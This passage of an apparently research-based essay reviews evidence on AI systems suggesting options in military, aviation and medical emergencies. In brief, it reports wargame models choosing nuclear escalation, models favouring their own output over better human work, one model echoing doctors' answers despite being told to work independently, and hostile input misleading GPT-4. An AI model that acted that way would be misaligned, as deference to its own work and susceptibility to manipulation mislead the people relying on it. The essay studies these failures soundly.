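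The prompt's wording had a smaller effect than the country. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) also found that rewording a prompt, or running it again, changed models' decisions.

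Models released around the start of 2026 were still inconsistent in these studies. The studies don't show whether models have become more or less aggressive since 2024, because the games, countries and available actions all differ. The options offered also affect how forceful a model appears. In arms-control scenarios, Jensen and colleagues originally let models choose only cooperation or refusal. When they allowed "none of the above" in a sample of scenarios, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control cases and proposed conditional cooperation every time.

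*Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how several models, including GPT-4o, and a sample of Americans responded to moral dilemmas. People tend to judge harm they cause by acting as worse than harm they allow by doing nothing, a tendency called omission bias, and the models showed it more strongly. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so rewording the question could reverse their advice.

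Suppose opening a floodgate would flood three farms but save a town. A language model might answer "no" both to a manager who asks "Should I open the gate?" and to one who asks "Should I keep the gate shut?", even though the first answer would let the town flood and the second would save it. Asking for a list of actions and their consequences avoids the yes-or-no question, but a model that favours inaction could still put "wait for more information" first, which is often the worst option when every minute does harm.

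Changes in wording did not flip human participants' answers in the same way, so that fault is less human than the omission bias. The researchers traced the biases to the training that turns a model into a chatbot. A chatbot trained to be cautious about recommending harm could plausibly show these biases in a moral dilemma and still play a tough national leader in a wargame. The models in the study are now old, so the sizes of the effects are a poor guide to those in current models.

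### Plans that only the machine could carry through

In ordinary chess, the best move is the one that works best when the same player also makes the later moves. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, studied what happens when a weaker partner makes some of those later moves, using two team versions of the game. In one, a coin toss before each move decides which partner plays it. In the other, one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses how to move it.

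Chess engines built to find near-perfect moves were poor partners for weaker players in team games. Even a good sacrifice is no use if the partner doesn't see the follow-up. Engines trained to allow for the weaker player's mistakes did better in the team games, although they were worse at ordinary chess. The weaker partners were also chess programs, including some trained to imitate human play, so the result still needs testing with people.

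An option generator can make the same mistake if it judges plans by how well they work when everyone carries them out perfectly. Suppose a flooded hospital needs evacuating. Plan X uses boats and six carefully timed handovers, and is worth 90 points if every handover goes right and 20 if any goes wrong. Plan Y takes a slower route by road with two handovers, and is worth 75 points if both go right and 60 otherwise.

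| Chance that each handover goes right | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9%, as in a simulation with few slips | 90 | 75 |
| 90%, as with a tired crew | 57 | 72 |

A system that tests both plans in an idealized simulation will recommend X because X performs better there. The crew, however, would do 15 points better on average with Y. COA-GPT's simulated battles have a similar weakness, since their units carry out orders without the confusion that real units face.

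Human experts also overestimate beginners, but a staff officer has usually seen the unit train and knows if it is slow at night. A model lacks this information unless someone supplies it. A designer could add random mistakes to the simulation, at rates taken from exercises, and rank the plans again. A hurried commander could instead look for the plan with the fewest steps that must all go right.

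### Stopping at the first attempt

People use an option generator partly because they stop searching for options early, but the generator can stop early too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and were poor at identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

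People often rely on their first idea. Klein's fire commanders were justified in doing so because they had to act quickly and had long experience. A language model can often generate another option within seconds, so stopping at its first is harder to justify if that option is merely the most common one in its training data.

The models' preference for their own output strengthens the earlier worry about letting one model both write and rank a list. GPT-5's preference for its own options in the moral dilemmas might not have been a mistake, but in Hong's tests the human work was better by Epoch's standards, so the preference there was a mistake. People also favor their own ideas, which is why a staff normally doesn't let the author of a plan be its only judge.

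Epoch's tasks were not emergencies, and most had little to do with choosing actions. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise its earlier round of 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short articles. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that needed judgment. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tentatively reached a similar conclusion about research. Planning in a crisis includes both well-defined work, such as calculating whether a helicopter has enough fuel, and judgments, such as whether to give up a town.

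### How different errors can help

If a person and a machine overlook different things, each can catch what the other misses. Suppose each misses the best option 30% of the time. If their misses are independent, both will miss it only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If they always miss it in the same situations, the machine adds nothing, and both will miss it 30% of the time.

Most real pairs probably lie somewhere between these extremes. Researchers often measure the overlap with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two parties are right or wrong together with how often that would happen by chance:

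kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here, agreement means that both find the best option or both miss it. Since each finds it 70% of the time, they would agree 58% of the time by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). Kappa is 0 if their misses are independent and 1 if they coincide. The chance that both miss is 9% plus 21% times kappa, or 19.5% when kappa is 0.5.

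Differences between the machine's errors and the person's help only if the person keeps searching and is willing to accept unfamiliar ideas. If the person stops searching half the time because the machine has already provided a list, the pair loses as much as it would from that overlap in errors. The same is true if the person rejects half of the good options that only the machine found.

| Situation (invented figures) | How often the pair fails to use the best option |
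|---|---|
| Independent misses, and the person accepts every good find | 9% |
| Misses overlap, with a kappa of 0.5 | 19.5% |
| Independent misses, but the person searches only half the time | 19.5% |
| Independent misses, but the person rejects half of the machine's good finds | 19.5% |
| Misses always coincide | 30% |

The table assumes that the person otherwise recognises the best option when it appears. In practice, good suggestions that the person rejects may be the hardest loss to avoid. A machine is most useful when it suggests something the person would never have considered, but such a suggestion can look like a mistake. The sergeant in the DASH-2 wargame who always thought of the same reconnaissance aircraft needed to be open to using a satellite.

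### How much the errors overlap

Researchers have measured how much human and machine errors overlap, though not for battle plans. In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues used kappa to compare the mistakes of people and image-recognition programs on the same pictures. The programs' errors overlapped with people's only slightly more than chance would predict, but different programs made very similar errors. Later programs, trained on far more images, made errors somewhat closer to people's. None of these programs were language models, and naming the object in a picture is a very different task from planning an evacuation.

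Language models also share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question has three wrong answers, two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

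This weakens the case for using a second model to catch options the first one missed. In the invented example, adding a second model whose misses were independent would cut the chance that the commander and every model miss the best option from 9% to 2.7%. If the two models always miss the same options, the chance stays at 9% and the commander has twice as much to read.

Jensen and colleagues' results suggest that the value of a second model depends on the question. On escalation, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly in how often they chose each option. On whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons, none did, because nearly every answer was no. These are differences in choices, not errors, and a second model that disagrees with the first may be worse.

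People and machines worked on the same problems in DASH-3, so the Air Force may already have the data to measure how much their failures overlap for whole plans. The published results don't compare those failures problem by problem. If the machines did well on exactly the problems where people failed, the two would make a strong team. Failures on the same problems would mean that those problems were hard for both.

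### How different errors can escape a checker

Unfamiliar errors cause more trouble when a person's job is to check the machine's work. Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers catch 80% of familiar errors but only 40% of unfamiliar ones. If a human planner gets 30% of options wrong, all in familiar ways, reviewers miss a fifth of those errors, leaving 6% of all options wrong and uncaught. If a machine gets only 10% wrong, but all in unfamiliar ways, reviewers miss three-fifths of those errors, which also leaves 6%.

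At these catch rates, the machine has to make only a third as many errors as the person for the same number of bad options to pass review. If the commander cares only about the options that pass, the machine does slightly better, because reviewers discard more of the human planner's options. Of the 76 human options that pass, 6 are bad (7.9%), compared with 6 of the machine's 96 (6.3%). Both calculations assume that reviewers never reject a good option.

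Unfamiliar errors seem to be a serious drawback, but less so as time runs out, because a hurried reviewer catches fewer errors of every kind. This favors whichever planner makes fewer errors in the first place.

| Time for checking (invented figures) | Familiar errors caught | Unfamiliar errors caught | Person's errors left | Machine's errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 30% | 10% |
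| Very little | 60% | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| Moderate | 80% | 40% | 6% | 6% |
| Plenty | 95% | 60% | 1.5% | 4% |

The human planner's options are safer than the machine's when there is plenty of time to check them, even though more of them start out wrong, but the machine's are safer when there is almost no time. The argument that strange errors make a machine too risky is therefore stronger for a staff planning next week's operation than for a pilot with two minutes of fuel, provided the machine is more accurate in the pilot's situation. The table also treats all errors as equally harmful. If the machine's rare failures kill people and the human planner's common ones waste fuel, equal percentages do not mean equal harm.

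Mechanical checks can easily catch some errors that people overlook, such as a phase line that isn't on an approved list. If half of the machine's errors were of that kind and a program removed them all, the share of its options that were wrong would fall from 10% to 5%, and the share that were wrong and missed by reviewers with moderate time would fall from 6% to 3%. The program couldn't detect that a plan needed a better-trained crew, and it wouldn't have caught an error like the choice of an infrared-guided weapon under cloud in DASH-2 unless someone had given it a rule about weather.

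An enemy can also search for errors that only machines make. In *Large Language Models in Wargaming*, Chen and Chu used GPT-4, now long out of date, to advise players attacking a defended command building in a commercial wargame, and found that misleading or hostile input could cause it to make errors. Enemies deceive human staffs too, but a trick that works on one copy of a widely used model is likely to work on the others, so an enemy could practise on its own copy first.

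Reviewers can learn what a machine's errors look like. If experience raised their catch rate from 40% to 80%, only 2% of the machine's options would be wrong and uncaught. But what they learn goes out of date when the supplier replaces the model. The Decoder notes that the types of error shift as models improve, with weaker models failing at basic execution. Officers who learned to look for invented phase lines may find none in a new version and conclude that it is safe, even though it has started to misread the mission. A unit could guard against this by logging the errors it catches and running the same scenarios through every new version before relying on it.

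## At what point in the decision the machine should contribute

A person who reviews a machine's plans joins the decision only after the machine has written them. Designers can instead have the person answer before seeing any options, or have the machine criticise the person's own plan. They can also build a machine that supplies only facts, or one that blocks the actions it rates worst. Each arrangement should affect the three losses differently.

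| Arrangement | Loss from the list | Loss from the choice | Loss from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options before the person thinks | Falls if the person would have missed a good option, rises if they stop looking for one | Rises if they follow a bad recommendation | Usually small, unless checking takes long |
| Options after a first answer | Falls, because the set includes the person's ideas and the machine's | Less risk of following bad advice, more risk of rejecting good advice | Adds the time for the first answer |
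| Criticism of the person's own options | Falls only if the criticism leads to new options | Falls if the criticism is sound | Adds time to read and respond |
| Continuous information without options | Depends on what the person can think of | Falls if the information highlights the right facts | Can fall, because the person prepares before the emergency |
| A restricted set | Rises if the set leaves out the best option, which the person can't add back | Falls if the set excludes the worst options | Falls if there is less to compare |

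The wildfire game tested a restricted set, but without a time limit. Experiments with pilots, doctors and members of the public have tested the other arrangements, usually two or three at a time.

### Pilots choosing where to land

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, gave professional pilots a realistic version of the airport problem. Each of the 32 pilots flew a simulated Airbus A320 with a tablet beside the controls. In an emergency, the tablet showed a map and a table of nearby airports, with the runway, the weather, the flying time and the fuel that would be left on arrival. The researchers divided the pilots into four groups of eight:

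- One group got recommendations. When an emergency began, the tablet ranked the airports and marked up to three as the best.
- Another got continuous support. Even in normal flight, the tablet coloured possible problems yellow or red, such as a wet runway. It adjusted the colours in an emergency but never recommended an airport.
- A third group got both, with coloured hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.
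- The last group got only the plain table, once an emergency had begun.

The system scored each airport with a formula that the researchers had tuned by hand. Missing a requirement lowered an airport's score more than exceeding one raised it. The system was not a language model and had not learned from data.

Every pilot faced the same three problems. An engine failed during the climb out of Geneva, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing. In the Hamburg case, the system's top recommendation was Hanover, the usual alternative. But other flights to Hamburg would be diverting there too, and the system took no account of traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that it considered only what was in the table. They counted a pilot as over-reliant if he or she chose Hanover without considering the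 traffic.

| Version of the system | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Rejected Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Pilots with recommendations were significantly more likely to make this mistake than pilots with the plain table. Only two pilots with recommendations thought of the traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options. The first column slightly overstates how well pilots did with the plain table, since two of them avoided Hanover only because Berlin was closer.

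The evidence that continuous support prevents over-reliance is weaker. Neither group with continuous support differed significantly from the pilots with the plain table, but neither clearly did better than the pilots given only recommendations. With eight pilots in each group, a gap as large as six pilots against three would arise by chance about one time in six.

The hints also influenced pilots, even though they weren't recommendations. The system coloured the slightly wet runway at Berlin red. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the wetness in a few words or didn't mention it. Many of those who saw the red colouring judged the runway safe but still found the wetness hard to ignore. A system can therefore influence a decision through the facts it highlights, even if it offers no options.

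The Hamburg closure was also the only one of the three problems without time pressure. The study therefore shows that recommendations can narrow experienced people's thinking even when they have time to think, but not whether time pressure makes this worse.

### Where the predicted advantages failed to appear

Zhang and colleagues expected recommendations to be fast, continuous support to be slower but safer, and the combination to be both fast and safe. But recommendations were no faster than continuous support in any of the three problems.

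After the engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner than pilots with the plain table, and the three versions did not differ clearly. In the heart-attack case, the most urgent, pilots with the plain table decided about as quickly as those with only recommendations or only continuous support, because pilots just checked the nearest airport. Pilots with both kinds of help were 82 seconds faster than those with only recommendations, a marginally significant difference. Decision times for the Hamburg closure were similar in all four groups.

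Recommendations saved less time than expected because pilots had to check them. Many of the pilots with both kinds of help had already chosen Casablanca, in Morocco, as the place to go in an emergency. When the system also recommended Casablanca, they had already done much of the checking before the emergency, when it caused no delay.

This preparation was easily wasted. The pilots with a failed engine spent several minutes securing it, and by then the aircraft had flown further and they had to reassess their situation. Before Hamburg closed, the pilots had mostly prepared for emergencies that needed a quick landing, but now they needed a convenient airport near their destination. Continuous support should therefore help most when people expect that kind of emergency and can decide at once.

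The heart-attack case also failed as a test of over-reliance. Four pilots in an earlier focus group had said they would rather fly to Faro in Portugal or return to Tenerife, so the researchers expected pilots to resist the recommendation to fly to Casablanca. Instead, 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight with the plain table. Fourteen said they would normally prefer Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer.

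In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the system was most useful for its quick overview of information they usually have to gather from several places. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. One pilot who had seen the recommendations worried about deciding too readily: "if it says so, then we'll take Hanover".

The pilots also flew alone. Airliners have a crew of two, and a second pilot might have mentioned the traffic. One participant said that a good captain keeps quiet until the first officer has spoken, because if the captain names an airport first, the first officer will probably agree.

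### Making people think first

Some AI systems apply the captain's rule by holding back their suggestion. This is an example of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick judgment so that the person has to reason about it. Hospitals used cognitive forcing before AI advisers became common, for instance in checklists and "time-outs" before a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion. People had to click a button to see it, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while a message on the screen indicated that the AI was processing the image. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

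When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion and explanation picked the wrong ingredient it suggested 64% of the time. Cognitive forcing reduced this to 48% and raised correct choices from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI got the same questions right 49% of the time, so cognitive forcing undid only part of the harm.

Across all the questions, forcing barely changed how often people found the right ingredient (57%, against 56% without it). Since they did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right, and the averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67% on those questions. Forcing therefore reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, and with this AI the two effects roughly cancelled out.

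Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. When the AI was wrong, the share of their answers that named both the right ingredient to replace and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11%. For everyone else it rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the method to AI-written plans, warns that too much disruption can overload people and make them perform worse.

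A 30-second wait matters little to a staff planning tomorrow's operation, but it is long for a pilot about to run out of fuel. If the model needs 30 seconds to draft its options anyway, the person could write down a first idea in that time without adding any delay. Answering first can still add time, as it did for the hurried people in the alien-medicine experiment, whose scores it did not clearly raise.

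### Evidence for and against the person's own ideas

Cognitive forcing delays the machine's answer, but people still get no help while they think. Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes an alternative called "evaluative AI", in which the person chooses which hypotheses to examine and the system shows the evidence for and against each. The system can also rule out unlikely possibilities or suggest new ones, but it doesn't have to recommend an answer.

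One way to build such a system is to calculate how strongly each fact supports a hypothesis:

weight of evidence = ln (chance of the fact if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the fact if it is false)

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose an ill passenger has pain spreading to one arm, which occurs in 40% of heart attacks and 10% of other cases. The weight of this symptom is ln 4, or 1.39. She also feels better after an antacid, which happens in 10% of heart attacks and 30% of other cases, so the weight of her relief is ln ⅓, or −1.10. If the two facts are independent, their weights add up to 0.29, which would raise a 25% chance of a heart attack to about 31%. A system that showed only its most likely answer might display "indigestion", and the captain would not learn about the 31% chance of a heart attack.

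*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on 302 members of the public, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices, without the model's answer. The researchers chose the 12 houses so that the model would be wrong on half of them.

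People who saw all the evidence agreed with the model's wrong answers 53% of the time, compared with 74% for those who saw its recommendation. They also disagreed with its right answers more often (24% compared with 18%). Both groups took about 18 minutes. A third group saw the evidence for the model's answer but not which answer it supported. They disagreed with right answers 41% of the time, often because they couldn't interpret the evidence and ignored it.

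Whether it is better to show people the evidence instead of a recommendation depends on how often the model is right. Suppose people behaved the same way with a better model. Even if every wrong answer they avoided became a right one, showing the evidence would produce more right decisions only if the model was right less than about 76% of the time. Above that, people would lose more right answers than they avoided wrong ones. Evidence can also mislead people as badly as a recommendation does. For one expensive house, the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price, and everyone who saw it and explained their choice picked medium.

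In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a particular theme was present in a set of 16 words, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who got a simple recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

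The recommendation did change the kind of mistakes people made. They needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, and people who knew more about the task were no less affected. Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias. But people without AI had been very cautious, so the lower threshold could also mean that people with AI missed fewer real themes. If a missed heart attack is much worse than an unnecessary diversion, a captain should divert on weaker evidence.

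In the house-price and word-theme tasks, people judged hypotheses, and the possible answers were fixed in advance. To apply the method to courses of action, a system would have to show the likely benefits and drawbacks of each action a commander is considering. This could reduce the loss from choosing poorly among those actions. To reduce the loss from leaving better actions off the list, the system would also have to suggest actions, because commanders won't ask for evidence about plans they haven't thought of.

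### Doctors deciding what to do next

The medical trials of language models that come closest to testing the choice of an action are those on treatment and the next steps in a patient's care. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh's group gave 92 doctors an hour to work through five cases based on real patients. The doctors decided on tests and treatment as information arrived in stages. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. They chose when to consult it, so the trial tested access to a model rather than its use at a particular point in the decision.

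Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, compared with 35.7% for those without it, a difference of 6.5 percentage points after statistical adjustment. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case. If these points were worth as much as those in the airport example, the help would be worthwhile as long as each minute of delay subtracted less than about 3.3 points. The extra time explains only a little of the improvement, because the difference was still 5.4 points after the researchers adjusted for time.

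However, the scoring favoured longer answers. Doctors earned points for appropriate actions and lost none for wrong ones, so a model that prompted them to write down more ideas could raise their scores without improving their judgment. Adjusting for answer length reduced the difference to 3.7 points, which was still significant. The researchers also rated how harmful the answers could be and found little difference. About 8% of the answers in each group could have caused severe harm.

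These results are better than those of the same group's diagnostic trial, in which access to GPT-4 made no clear difference. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* points out that the tasks, available information and scoring all differed, so the contrast doesn't prove that language models help more with treatment than with diagnosis.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors an hour to work through up to six cases with GPT-4, which was instructed to act as a partner in diagnosis. One group saw the model's suggestions before giving their own answers. The other answered first, using ordinary reference sources, then saw the suggestions and could revise. The model offered five diagnoses and seven next steps, although the doctors had to give only three of each. It could then produce a table that compared its ideas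 with the doctor's and criticised both, so the trial tested options and criticism together.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before they saw the model's suggestions | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, after revising | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the model's suggestions first | 85% |
| The model alone | 87% |

Overall scores did not differ statistically significantly between doctors who saw the model's suggestions before answering and those who answered first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a doctor would act on, those who saw the suggestions first scored 8.9 points higher. The model still helped the doctors who answered first, whose scores on these parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 when they revised their answers.

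The doctors who saw the model's suggestions first took about 10½ minutes per case, compared with 11½ for those who answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the procedure, the difference grew to a minute and a half and was statistically significant.

The model may have been less useful as a second opinion because it had already read the doctor's answers. It was instructed to analyse each case independently, but it seems not to have done so, and it often returned the doctor's own answers with a few additions. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it had not. For next steps, the corresponding figures were 52% and 24%.

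A designer can prevent this by having the model write its options from the patient's records alone while the doctor thinks. The system could hold the options back until the doctor has answered, and only then give the model the doctor's answer to criticise. Everett and colleagues did not test this version, so there is still no fair comparison of the two orders. The same problem could weaken a model that criticises a commander's plan, since a model that tends to agree with the plan will miss its faults.

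Both trials used written cases and a model that is now far out of date, and the doctors had about ten minutes or more for each case. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies that measured time and found that using a model added 0.4 minutes on average, with an uncertainty range from about four minutes saved to five minutes lost. Hospitals can't yet assume that a language model will make an urgent decision faster.

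### When the pair does better than either alone

In both trials, doctors with a model did better than doctors without one but not better than the model alone, so neither trial showed complementarity. In the treatment trial, GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, almost the same as doctors who used it.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI when the AI was better.

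A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), reaches a similar overall result. It uses AI agents to find new experiments, extract their results and update the average. In its current average, people and machines working together perform 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The uncertainty ranges of the newer and earlier estimates overlap, so the difference doesn't establish that people and machines have become worse at working together.

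The same behaviour can produce either result. Suppose, for example, that a person working alone is right 70% of the time. Working with a machine, they correct half of its wrong suggestions but reject one in ten of its right ones.

| Machine alone | Person alone | Together | Complementarity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% right | 70% right | 74% right | Yes |
| 85% right | 70% right | 84% right | No |

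The person has many errors to correct and few good suggestions to spoil when working with the weaker model, but spoils slightly more than they correct with the stronger one. If people keep checking in the same way as models improve, their changes could eventually do more harm than good, unless they get better at choosing which suggestions to reject.

A machine can be useful even without complementarity. In the second row, the person does 14 points better with the machine than without it. If the law or military doctrine requires a person to decide, that gain is the main reason to provide the tool. Comparing the pair with the machine alone instead shows how much accuracy is lost by having a person make the final choice. In medicine or war, people may accept that loss because they want somebody to be responsible.

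These averages mostly come from experiments in which the machine had all the information the person had, and sometimes more. Complementarity is more likely when the person has relevant information that the machine lacks and a chance to use it. Information about the traffic at Hanover was of this kind, and recommendations made pilots less likely to use it.

### When seconds count and when minutes remain

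The case for showing options first is strongest when a person has no workable idea and almost no time. A novice with 30 seconds may spend them all on a poor first answer and see the model's options too late. Showing even an imperfect list at the start could prevent the worst result, which is doing nothing. The doctors who saw the model's suggestions first also made better decisions about what to do, so saving time this way need not lower the quality of decisions.

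But showing options first saves time only if the person can act on them quickly. The pilots saved little time with recommendations because they stopped to check them. The short list that suits novices, with a note on how each action could fail, would therefore also suit anyone who has only seconds to decide. Where an emergency is foreseeable, the list can also help people prepare for it, so that they recognise a good option during the emergency.

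When people have several minutes left, there is a stronger case for having them write down their own answer before they see the machine's. Their idea then stays among the options even if the machine omits it. They may also mention a fact that isn't in the system, such as an allergy or a blocked road. The officers of the brigade at Fort Polk worked this way when they designed their defence before using AI to write the order. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, recommends compulsory periods of reflection in military planning exercises to reduce automation bias. Staff could practise answering first in these exercises, where delay does no harm.

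Suppose a commander thinks for three minutes before seeing the machine's list, and that this raises the chance of finding a plan that scores 20 points higher than anything on it. To justify the delay, the chance must rise by more than 15 percentage points if each minute subtracts 1 point from a plan's score, and by more than 75 if each minute subtracts 5. If delay does no harm until a hard deadline, the three minutes only have to fit in the time left.

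The pilot and doctor studies support different conclusions partly because the machines had different information. The doctors' model could read the whole written case, and on its own it scored higher than they did. The pilots' system had no information about traffic, which several pilots considered on their own. An experienced commander who has just spoken to people on the ground therefore has more reason to answer before the machine does than a newcomer reading the same reports as the machine, even if both have ten minutes to decide.
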